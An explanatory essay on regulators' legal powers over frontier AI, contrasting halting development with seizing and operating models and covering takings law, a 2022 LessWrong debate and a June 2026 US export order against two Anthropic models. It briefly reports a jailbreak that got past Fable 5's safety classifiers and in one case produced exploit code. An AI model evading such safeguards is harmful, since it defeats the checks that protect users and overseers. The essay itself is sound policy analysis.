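# Legal powers of regulators over frontier AI systems: pausing development versus controlling operation

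## What stopping, seizing and operating an AI system mean

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software and services that run it. A few companies build these systems, and governments are still working out what legal power they should have over them. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

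If an AI system is too dangerous to leave to its maker, whether it is safe to give a regulator power over it may depend on which power the regulator gets. Ordering a company to stop training a model gives an official nothing to use, whereas an official who holds a copy of the model and the machines to run it could put it to work. This difference is the basis of a claim, made in a 2022 online exchange, that regulators can slow AI development but have neither the legal power nor the ability to seize and operate AI. The claim is hard to test without separating the two powers, because phrases like "government control of AI" cover both.

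### What an authority could get hold of

The activities a regulator could stop and the assets it could seize change over a model's life. The 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and other researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, divided that life into development, deployment and post-deployment. It argued that governments would have to intervene in all three stages because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, deployed models are hard to keep from misuse, and models spread fast. To analyse seizure, it helps to divide the stages slightly further into training, internal use, release, operation and withdrawal.

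In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through specialised chips to produce weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Compute, the processing needed to train or run a model, is often measured in operations. It is the easiest part of training for an outsider to reach, because chips sit in buildings and draw a lot of electricity. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the option of restraining AI, describes a regime that controls compute. The regime sets thresholds for training compute, gathers all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and tracks chip production so that new chips go only to those centres. Existing models keep running. But if catastrophically dangerous models already existed, authorities would also have to monitor the running of models and watch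 even small clusters able to run the dangerous ones.

Halting training midway also leaves partly trained weights on the developer's disks. The developer can resume the run from these weights, so someone has to decide whether and when to allow that.

Internal use means that a developer runs a model inside the company, before or without releasing it. A stop at this stage has to apply to employees, their accounts and the company's own servers, because there are no customers to cut off. OpenAI imposed such a stop on itself in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in its safety framework. It paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited network access. Perez notes that development continued.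 Limiting internal use is therefore a separate measure from halting development, even within one firm.

How a company releases a model determines how much an authority can stop later. A company that publishes the weights can't recall them, and no authority can find every copy. Most frontier developers keep the weights and let customers send requests to the model over an API, an interface to the company's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the weights then never leave those servers. An export control on the weights alone would therefore not affect ordinary users, but it would restrict the developer's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

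Operation is the hardest stage to describe, because many frontier models now work as agents: programs that plan a task and carry it out with tools, accounts and other software. Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt such a system, and different parties control them:

- the model itself, which the provider can stop from producing new output;
- the interfaces to tools and services, usually under the deployer's control;
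- the server on which the agent's program runs, which belongs to the deployer or a cloud company;
- the servers on which the model runs, under the model provider;
- the chips beneath them;
- the power supply, in the hands of a utility or data centre.

A halt at any one of these sites is only partial. If the provider stops the model, instructions already issued may still go through. If the deployer shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program elsewhere, and the model continues to serve everyone else. No halt can recall a message or payment already sent. Perez also observes that public regulators cannot act at these sites themselves. They have to order somebody else to act, which gives some support to the 2022 claim so far as it concerns ability.

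After a model is withdrawn, the developer still has its weights unless someone destroys them. US law already has a remedy, which is to order the model's deletion. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A later order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built from its surveillance images and barred it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. The FTC did not take possession of the models in either case, and it had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Perez thinks this is the remedy's weak point, since weights are quick to copy and hard to recognise after further training.

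### Six powers

| Power | What the authority may do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | Make the owner report facts or hand over records | A tax office asks a shop for its accounts |
| Conditional permission | Allow an activity only on terms that it sets | A council licenses a bar to open until midnight |
| Halting release or operation | Order the owner to stop offering or running something that exists | A food inspector closes a restaurant kitchen |
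| Halting development | Order the owner to stop making something | A building inspector stops work on a half-built house |
| Custody | Take possession of a thing, without necessarily using it | The police tow a car and keep it in a pound |
| Operating power | Run the thing, or direct in detail how its owner runs it | An education ministry takes over a failing school |

The ranking is rough, and its steps are uneven. A halt order, which is a binding order to stop developing, releasing or running a system, gives an authority no AI it didn't already have. But an authority with custody of the weights needs only enough compute to run the model, so it might be able to operate the system well before any law allows it to.

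A regulator using one of the lower powers can also end up exercising a higher one. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers share safety-test results and details of large compute clusters with the government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* is right that this was not seizure. But if the government demanded the weights themselves so that officials could run their own tests, it would in practice be taking custody of them, even though the demand would formally be a request for information.

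Conditional permission can also become operation. If the terms are so detailed that the owner has no decisions left, the agency is operating the system through the owner's staff. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists three American regimes that don't go that far as templates for licensing AI models. They are the certification of aircraft designs, the staged approval of drugs, and the accident-prevention rules for nuclear plants. In all three, the owner runs the business and the agency checks it against requirements. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to control AI laboratories, reached the early conclusion that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

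### Who counts as a regulator

A regulator is a public body that a statute empowers to set or enforce rules on others' activity, such as an aviation authority that grounds an airliner. Presidents, defence ministries and courts are not regulators, though they can all affect what happens to an AI system.

A president may hold emergency powers that no regulator has. A defence ministry is often a customer, with a contract it can renegotiate or cancel. Courts can order a stop or overturn one ordered by someone else, but they are slow and generally wait for someone to bring a claim. Regulators in many fields can issue orders that take effect immediately, with review by a judge only afterwards.

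Some bodies are hard to classify. The Commerce Department, which sent the June 2026 order, is a cabinet department under the president. But its Bureau of Industry and Security administers export rules under a 2018 statute, and in that role the department fits the definition of a regulator. Rozenshtein thought those rules were the most likely basis for the order. The classification matters because the 2022 claim covers only regulators. It could be true even if a president had the power that regulators are claimed to lack, so it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about officials running a dangerous system.

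### Forbidding an activity and taking property

American law treats stopping an owner differently from replacing one, as two wartime mining cases show. In 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War, ordered nonessential gold mines to close because it wanted their miners and machinery for more useful metals. Operators had seven days to stop breaking new ore and doing development work, and sixty days to stop everything except upkeep and safety work. The owners sued for compensation and lost in the Supreme Court in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). The Court reasoned that the government had never occupied, used or taken possession of the mines, and had no need for them or their gold.

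On 1 May 1943, with a national coal strike looming, President Roosevelt directed the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of coal mines and operate them. Officials had the American flag flown at each mine and put up placards declaring it United States property. At the Pewee Coal Company, the government appointed the company's own president as operating manager and told him to carry on, according to the Court of Claims' *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950). All nine justices of the Supreme Court still agreed in 1951 that this was a taking. They split over who should bear the operating losses, and a narrow majority upheld an award of $2,241.26 against the government. A government can therefore exercise operating power through the people already running a business, without putting its own officials in charge.

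The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment underlies both cases. It requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that the government must pay for what it physically takes, while a looser standard applies to rules that restrict how owners use their property. Under the ruling, a permit may still require its holder to let officials in for reasonable health and safety checks, according to a summary on the legal-news site JD Supra.

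The government may still owe compensation for a prohibition, however. The gold-mine ruling relied on the war and on the order being temporary, and the Court accepted that regulation can reduce the value of property so far that it becomes a taking. A permanent ban on running a model would leave its developer with a very expensive asset it could not lawfully use. Laws that force a sale are even harder to classify. When Congress told TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or see it banned, TikTok argued that the choice was itself an unlawful taking. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, examines that claim.

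The mining cases are a poor match for model weights, because a government can copy weights and leave the owner's copy in place. It would probably still owe compensation. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that trade-secret law is the main protection for weights, and that the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. In that case, the Environmental Protection Agency had used one pesticide maker's confidential data to approve rival products. The maker still had its data, but the Court required compensation for the period in which the statute had promised secrecy. A developer might have a weaker claim under a licensing law that made no such promise, although scholars disagree about this. Emergencies can also excuse the government from paying.

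None of this forbids seizure. The clause requires the government to pay for property it takes, but whether an official has authority to take it is a separate question. In the gold-mine case, the Supreme Court remarked that an owner who thinks an order arbitrary would ordinarily ask a court to block it, and cited its 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

### Five questions for every case

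The name of a power tells you little about how dangerous it is in official hands. A halt that one minister can impose for any reason and never has to lift is a different thing from a halt that expires unless a judge renews it. Five questions bring out the difference:

1. Who may act?
2. On what evidence?
3. Against what?
4. Subject to whose review?
5. With what restart conditions, meaning what must someone show or do before the halted activity may resume?

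Businesses that use AI models cannot inspect them, and regulators are only starting to build the capacity to evaluate them, so both depend heavily on what the developer reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a long-running dispute over whether rules should apply to models or to their uses. Supporters of rules on uses want developers to be free to experiment without licences, while supporters of rules on models would put the burden on a few developers and leave everyone else alone. The choice matters for a halt order because an order against one use leaves the model available for all the others.

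According to Perez, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 under its own statutory emergency power, without a court's prior approval. Its evidence was preliminary, because a second crash had happened only days before and nobody had yet established the cause. The order covered every 737 MAX that a US airline operated or that flew in US airspace, but allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to the nearest planned landing. Courts could review the order only after the FAA had issued it. The order had no end date, and the airlines kept their aircraft while it was in force. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the corrective work, including changes to the flight-control software, that each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

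## The 2022 argument that regulators can only slow things down

In April 2022, a commenter writing as Tamgen argued that an AI regulator could delay developers but could not take an AI system away from them and run it. The grounding of the 737 MAX had a similar limit, since airlines kept their aircraft throughout. Tamgen was replying to Aiyen in the comments on an essay by Matthew Lowenstein on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI.

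Lowenstein published the essay, *The Regulatory Option*, on 11 April 2022. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions differ. Lowenstein believed that nobody knew how to align AGI (make it pursue the goals its makers intend) and that it would arrive so soon that humanity had almost no chance of surviving. On those assumptions, any delay is valuable.

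To gain time, Lowenstein proposed an "FDA for Artificial Intelligence", named after the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Lowenstein thought that regulation has a terrible record of making consumers, workers and investors better off, but is very good at stalling growth. Most mistakes in drafting a rule obstruct somebody, which is useful if the aim is to hold an industry up rather than help it thrive safely. Lowenstein therefore welcomed vague wording, giveaways to special interests and arbitrary powers for officials and courts. If an agency made developers fill in forms about their effect on jobs, they would have less time for building AGI. Lowenstein guessed, without offering a calculation, that intrusive agencies would halt AGI indefinitely in at least 5% of the possible worlds that had them.

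Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* uses the same analogy for the opposite purpose. It compares frontier AI to medicine in the snake-oil era and looks to the FDA's history for ways to reduce AI's risks, keep its benefits and build public trust.

### The custodian objection

Aiyen advised against the plan in the strongest terms, worrying that regulation would hinder alignment work. Aiyen also worried that the agency might end up controlling a superintelligence, in which case officials with poor incentives or bad intentions would direct humanity's future.

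When Tamgen asked for more detail, Aiyen first claimed that the FDA's delays kill far more people than they save. In Aiyen's view, officials who let patients die for political convenience would not be "safe custodians of AI", especially if AI advanced so far that they no longer had to answer to voters. Aiyen did not expect democracy to prevent this, because voters don't understand AI and so cannot punish bad decisions about it. A democratic government could also become desperate if it feared that a rival country might gain unchallengeable power.

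The evidence about the FDA came from blog posts, and Tamgen did not dispute it. Tamgen replied that regulators can slow things down but cannot seize an AI and operate it, so they would not be its custodians. In Tamgen's view, they lack the legal power to do so and would not be capable of doing anything with the system if they had it. Tamgen added that the discussion was about slowing things down before AGI, not about what happens afterwards.

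### Three premises

Tamgen's reply combines a premise about law, a premise about ability and a premise about timing. Different evidence would refute each.

The legal premise is that regulators have no authority to seize or operate an AI system. A statute that gave a regulator custody of model weights, or let it direct how a developer runs a model, would refute this for the country that passed it. Laws in other fields are less direct evidence. Some nuclear and bank regulators are allowed to take over what they regulate, which shows that legislatures do grant such powers, but not that any has done so for AI. In 2022 the premise was also partly a prediction, because the agency under discussion did not yet exist and its powers would depend on its founding statute. Lowenstein wanted that statute to be vague and to grant generous arbitrary powers, which would make it easier for officials to argue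 that they were allowed to run a confiscated model.

According to the ability premise, regulators couldn't do anything with an AI system even if they had one. This would be false of a regulator that had a copy of the weights, enough compute to run them and a few competent engineers, whether or not it knew how to train a frontier model. It might not need its own engineers if it could give orders to the developer's, as the US government gave orders to the president of the Pewee Coal Company in 1943. The premise may well have been true of every regulator in 2022, but it depends on staffing and equipment, which a government can change within a few years.

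The timing premise is that the slowdown comes before AGI and the danger of official custody comes after it. This would fail if systems short of AGI were already dangerous enough to be worth seizing. OpenAI restricted Astra because of worries about cyberattacks, which suggests that this is a realistic possibility. The premise would also fail if the agency kept its powers once AGI arrived. Agencies rarely close on schedule, and a successful delay would give this one more years to become established. Aiyen's objection was mainly about the period after AGI, when officials might escape accountability, so the earlier timing of the slowdown does not answer it unless something makes the powers lapse.

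Neither a lack of legal authority nor a lack of technical ability is enough alone to stop an agency from controlling a system. An agency with authority but no engineers can order the developer's staff to operate the system, and one that has the weights and the engineers can operate it illegally. Tamgen's reply therefore requires the agency to lack both authority and ability for as long as it exists.

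### Whether bureaucracies pursue missions

Aiyen had cited Nazism and the persecution of the Uighurs. Lowenstein also answered these examples, arguing that permanent regulatory bureaucracies have never committed atrocities in pursuit of a mission and are not capable of it. The Holocaust, on this account, was not the work of an agency like a chemical-safety bureau. Lowenstein argued that such agencies do harm by blocking useful things, such as cheaper EpiPens or new nuclear reactors, and added that the FDA had to be pushed to take part in Operation Warp Speed even when the US government wanted Covid vaccines quickly.

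This plausibly describes what agencies do when left to themselves, though Lowenstein offered no survey of cases to support the word "never". It is weaker as a description of what a government can make them do. In 1943 the Interior Department, a permanent bureaucracy, took possession of coal mines because the president told it to. Warp Speed fits this pattern too, since it went ahead despite the reluctance Lowenstein described.

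Lowenstein also answered that an AI under anyone's control, even a dictator's, would be better than an AI under nobody's. Lowenstein thus accepted the danger Aiyen described but considered it less bad than extinction. Aiyen feared suffering on an astronomical scale, and someone who takes that possibility seriously could reasonably consider it worse than extinction.

An older online exchange dealt with a more general version of the custodian objection. One participant had argued for a regulatory body, and a critic objected that if fallible humans cannot be trusted to develop AI, a committee of fallible humans won't help. The proposer responded by suggesting a system modeled on Germany's TÜV, the technical inspection associations that began by certifying pressure vessels, in which AI systems would be sorted into danger classes, with stronger safeguards for the higher ones. Another participant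 replied that a regulatory body need not be less fallible than the people it regulates, and that it may be enough for its weaknesses, errors and corruptions to be different from theirs.

The point about different errors works well for a body that can only refuse. If developers tend to overlook danger and inspectors tend to exaggerate it, a dangerous system has to get past both. The point is much weaker for a body that can act alone, because an agency that can run a model can do harm without anyone else making a mistake. The proposal for a TÜV avoided this problem. Independent institutions would test systems against published standards, and the proposer expressly did not want a powerful agency deeply involved in every project.

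A later discussion applied similar reasoning to a worldwide ban on AI research. A commenter asked what a corrupt enforcement agency could do beyond letting some chips escape its monitoring. An agency that only counts chips may not be able to do much else, but one whose inspectors work inside the data centres would be closer to the model weights.

### Civilian restraint and military use

Governments may have missions even if their regulators don't. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argued that governments are poor stewards of AI because their incentives lead them to seek short-term benefits, compete with other governments and favour well-organised groups. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expected governments to neglect it.

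Tabarrok's main historical example was nuclear technology. Governments cracked down on civilian use while racing each other to build the most dangerous weapons in history. He wrote that the civilian industry is now worse than stagnant, while every major geopolitical flashpoint has a nuclear-armed state on at least one side. He expected regulation to likewise slow AI overall but speed up weapons, propaganda and population control relative to everything else.

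If he is right, the 2022 claim could be true and still be little reassurance, because a regulator could leave the state with the strongest AI by restraining everyone else, without handling any model itself.

In the comments on another copy of Tabarrok's essay, David Mathers replied that regulating private AI developers and spending on military AI are separate choices. A state can leave developers alone and still spend heavily on military AI, or restrict them without spending more. He added that companies are doing much of the basic science for commercial reasons, so slowing them would also slow military AI, even if the government didn't intend it.

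Mathers's point about the dial seems right, and it helps Tamgen. A defence ministry can buy AI without a regulator, so the objection has to show that a regulator adds to the danger. His point about basic science depends on the exemptions. If a halt applied to commercial training runs but not military ones, the same companies could carry on under government contracts. A LessWrong commenter called Rudi C feared this sort of "selective pause", in which centralised powers continue while others stop, and thought it would end in totalitarianism. Another commenter, Wei Dai, supported a pause partly because he thought that AGI itself increases the risk of totalitarianism, and that a pause would give people time to work out how to avoid it.

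Tabarrok's other example was the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes US agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Environmentalists won the law they wanted, and it now obstructs clean energy. According to Tabarrok, oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. A commenter called tlevin objected that one failure proves little without a comparison to successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals. The NEPA example also partly supports Lowenstein, because on Tabarrok's account the law began to obstruct different groups but remained a tool for obstruction. Tabarrok did not suggest that it had given any agency the power to operate oil wells.

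### A bad regulator or none

Tamgen's other main argument was that having no regulator would be worse for AI than for drugs. Without the FDA, more people would get treatments and some would die from them, but the overall result might be better. If nobody regulated AI, competition would drive progress without a good safety plan, and everyone might die. A bad AI regulator could therefore be worth having even if a bad drug regulator is not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, made much the same argument in reply to Tabarrok. He wrote that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong, but think worlds that don't regulate AGI are "even more doomed".

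Leaving other drawbacks aside, the argument implies that a regulator is worth having only if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than it raises the chance that officials will misuse AI just as catastrophically. The reduction cannot exceed the chance of catastrophe without a regulator, so someone who puts that chance near 100%, as Lowenstein did, can accept a much larger added risk of misuse than someone who puts it at 10%.

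Richard Ngo made this point in the same discussion, without the algebra. He wrote that people who put the risk at 10% had been natural allies of those who put it above 80%, but might not be anymore. He thought the regulation that the more pessimistic group considered sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse at alignment than companies. Kokotajlo asked which regulations he meant, but no reply in the thread listed them.

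Some commenters tried to estimate the effects of a pause. Matthew Barnett counted the direct harm of delaying AGI by a year as the deaths of about 0.7% of people, the share who died each year before the Covid pandemic. This is probably a high estimate because it assumes that AGI would have saved all of them. Kokotajlo thought that a one-year pause right around the time of AGI would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett found an effect that large hard to believe because he put the total risk at not much above 10%. Neither estimate of a pause's effects includes *c*, the risk from officials, although Barnett gave possible totalitarianism as a further reason to oppose strong controls.

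The comparison with drugs has other limits. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, under which a product needs an agency's permission before it can go on sale. It finds that this approach fits frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, risks may spread, and many parties share the work of building and deploying a system. The difficulty of defining the product matters for custody. A drug agency can examine a pill and the trial data, but an agency that cannot say exactly what it is approving has a reason to ask for everything, including the weights.

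### Capture, and the cost to safety research

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the firms it is supposed to regulate. One commenter on Lowenstein's essay argued that the FDA is so good at impeding progress because it protects established drug companies. The commenter said AI developers would likewise capture their regulator and use its official approval as cover for work whose dangers were not obvious. Someone replied that some approval process was still better than none, and that a wrongly approved system would be no more likely to go wrong than one nobody had checked.

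Another commenter saw an advantage in regulatory capture because it tends to leave a few large firms, which can agree to slow down more easily than many firms can. Carpenter (2024) offered some support for this, noting that approval regulation is more feasible when there are fewer producers. But concentration also makes it easier for a government to obtain frontier weights, which bears directly on the 2022 claim. If only three companies hold the weights, the government has only three companies to deal with.

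*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, objected to concentration for a related reason. It argued that people with full access to a powerful model have far more power than those limited to a restricted service, and that very few would have full access under licensing. On this argument, the dangerous custodian could be a company. Kokotajlo, who supported some regulation, also feared that regulatory capture would exempt the big corporations that most needed to pause, and said this fear was part of why he left OpenAI.

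Lowenstein took the risk that regulation would backfire by hindering alignment research "very, very seriously". Even if a law exempted such research, courts could read the exemption so narrowly that researchers became subject to the agency as soon as they turned on a computer. DeepMind could easily pay for compliance, while the small Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment, might find its research illegal. Tamgen doubted this, because regulation usually arrives where a product could harm consumers and MIRI had no products. That reasoning applies better to rules on release than to a halt on development, since a limit on training or compute would apply to a laboratory whether or not it had customers.

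The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn turned similar worries into fiction in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, published in July 2023. In one story, a manager orders a safety researcher to stop investigating capabilities that worry her and to work only on getting the model past the regulator, which objects to a flaw in the model's face recognition. In another, an agency refuses compute for a harmless experiment on how models work, while approving huge training runs for defence contractors. A character explains that the agency has procedures rather than goals. Lowenstein had found this reassuring, since an agency without goals would not set out to do evil, but 1a3orn's point was that it would not try to reduce the risk of extinction either. The stories illustrate ways regulation could increase the risk but, as 1a3orn acknowledged, give no evidence of how common they would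 be.

### How halting could become control

Tamgen's reply defeats the custodian objection only if a power to halt remains only a power to halt. No one in the exchange argued that it would, and there are at least three ways it might not.

The simplest is leverage. Suppose an agency can stop a model indefinitely and the law sets no conditions for restarting it. Before allowing a restart, the agency could demand, for example, changes to the model, a copy of the weights or priority for government users. It would be steering the system through the developer's engineers, without the legal power to operate it. How much it could demand depends on restart conditions and judicial review, which Tamgen did not mention.

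A halt can also lead to custody because some developers may evade it. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* summarises academic proposals from before 2022, including several from academics who doubted that regulation would hold and wanted the state to take part in development instead. Kaushal and Nolan (2015) observed that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to evade them. They proposed government funding for AGI projects that met certain criteria, possibly as an "AI Manhattan Project". Kokotajlo's 2024 suggestions covered a similar range, from requiring developers to report their internal systems' capabilities to the public to moving all AGI research into a single United Nations project, whose member countries would vote on each major training run. The reporting rule gives officials information, whereas the UN project would put the most powerful AI under an international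 body's control. People who want to slow AI down can therefore come to support custody for the same reasons.

Finally, a legislature can add powers to an existing agency. By then the agency has staff, inspectors and some working knowledge of where the models are, so the ability premise has already weakened by the time the legal premise fails. Carpenter suggested that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would help if true. But NEPA suggests that people who win a law may not be able to regain control of it once others find uses for it.

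A careful statute could block much of this by setting restart conditions in advance, forbidding the agency to keep model weights, and making the agency's powers expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed them. Lowenstein's plan had no such limits, and some of them would have defeated its purpose, since developers could also have learned from clear restart conditions how to get past the agency.

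## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, rather than a law written for AI, to take two frontier models off the market. Export controls are rules on what goods, software and know-how companies may send abroad, and they gave officials no power to seize the models or run them. But to get the models back online, Anthropic agreed to terms that also covered models it had not yet released. Tamgen's 2022 reply to Aiyen did not account for this kind of leverage.

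### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products ran on the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic rated it above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

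Herrera and Nolan (2026) trace the government's intervention to tests of Fable 5 that week by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. The Trump administration, already in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, soon heard about it.

According to an official cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials tried for hours on Friday 12 June to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government telephoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national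 access to either model, anywhere in the world, with no exception for Anthropic's own employees. The company had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let the company supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The letter left Fable 5 under the original restriction. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

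### How export law reached a running model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An engineer on a temporary visa counts as a foreign person, but citizens and permanent residents do not.

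The Bureau normally publishes a list of the items it controls. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce had not previously used one to cut off access for all foreigners worldwide.

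The government did not publish the Anthropic letter, and Perez, writing in October, described its legal basis as unstated. But Bloomberg had published the text on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

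It is doubtful that either power covers the use of a model. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Bureau already had that authority. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote.

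Commerce could reply that access to a model gradually releases its technology. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. The Harvard essay found the argument weak. The regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a model's answers one.

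Rozenshtein suggested a different argument, that an answer useful for building a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. This argument would be easier to defend if the rule covered only particular answers. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, so Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were so poor that only a complete ban would work.

The order's breadth is another difficulty, because the military-intelligence regulation concerns a short list of countries but the letter covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Mayer Brown called this use of the regulation unprecedented. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had consulted other departments and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. Their letter was published on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration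 Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July, saying that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

No court had to approve the order beforehand. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, leaving the court little time to rule. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court. A developer that receives such a letter can therefore expect to obey it for some time, even if it is unlawful.

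In November 2026 the Bureau issued a new rule that formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had already said it would not enforce. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this removed the listed control on the weights of advanced models, while other parts of the new rule tightened controls on chips. Unless the Bureau writes another rule, an order against a model will again have to be a letter to one company.

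### What the order left alone

Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic could still train models, its American staff could still use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 internally, and its customers could still use all its older models. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Of the six powers, the letter formally used conditional permission, since it required a licence and included instructions for applying. In practice it halted release, because Anthropic could not obtain an individual licence for each foreigner among hundreds of millions of users.

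The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal earlier that day and failed to get it. The letter's rule about foreigners then led to one, but only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that verified its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans.

This makes export law an unreliable way to halt AI. It works best against a mass-market service with anonymous users. It would do much less against a company that sells to a few hundred American firms, and it would have little effect on a developer that kept a dangerous model to itself and staffed the project with US citizens. Yet some of the gravest dangers that people want regulators to prevent could arise during training or internal use. Export law also does not address misuse by domestic criminals.

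The order's one effect on work inside Anthropic was that the company's foreign employees lost access to the two models until Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

### The dispute over the evidence

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users might obtain the models, but he gave no evidence for it. Officials and their allies gave more detail in public. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to either fix it or withdraw the model. He described the export order as a reluctant last resort.

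An official gave a different reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. If that was the real purpose, Anthropic could not have ended the halt by changing its safeguards. The seriousness of the jailbreak would also matter little, since a government with unpatched computers might want time to patch them whenever a very capable hacking tool appears.

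Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same evening, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. When it later studied Amazon's report in detail, it found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

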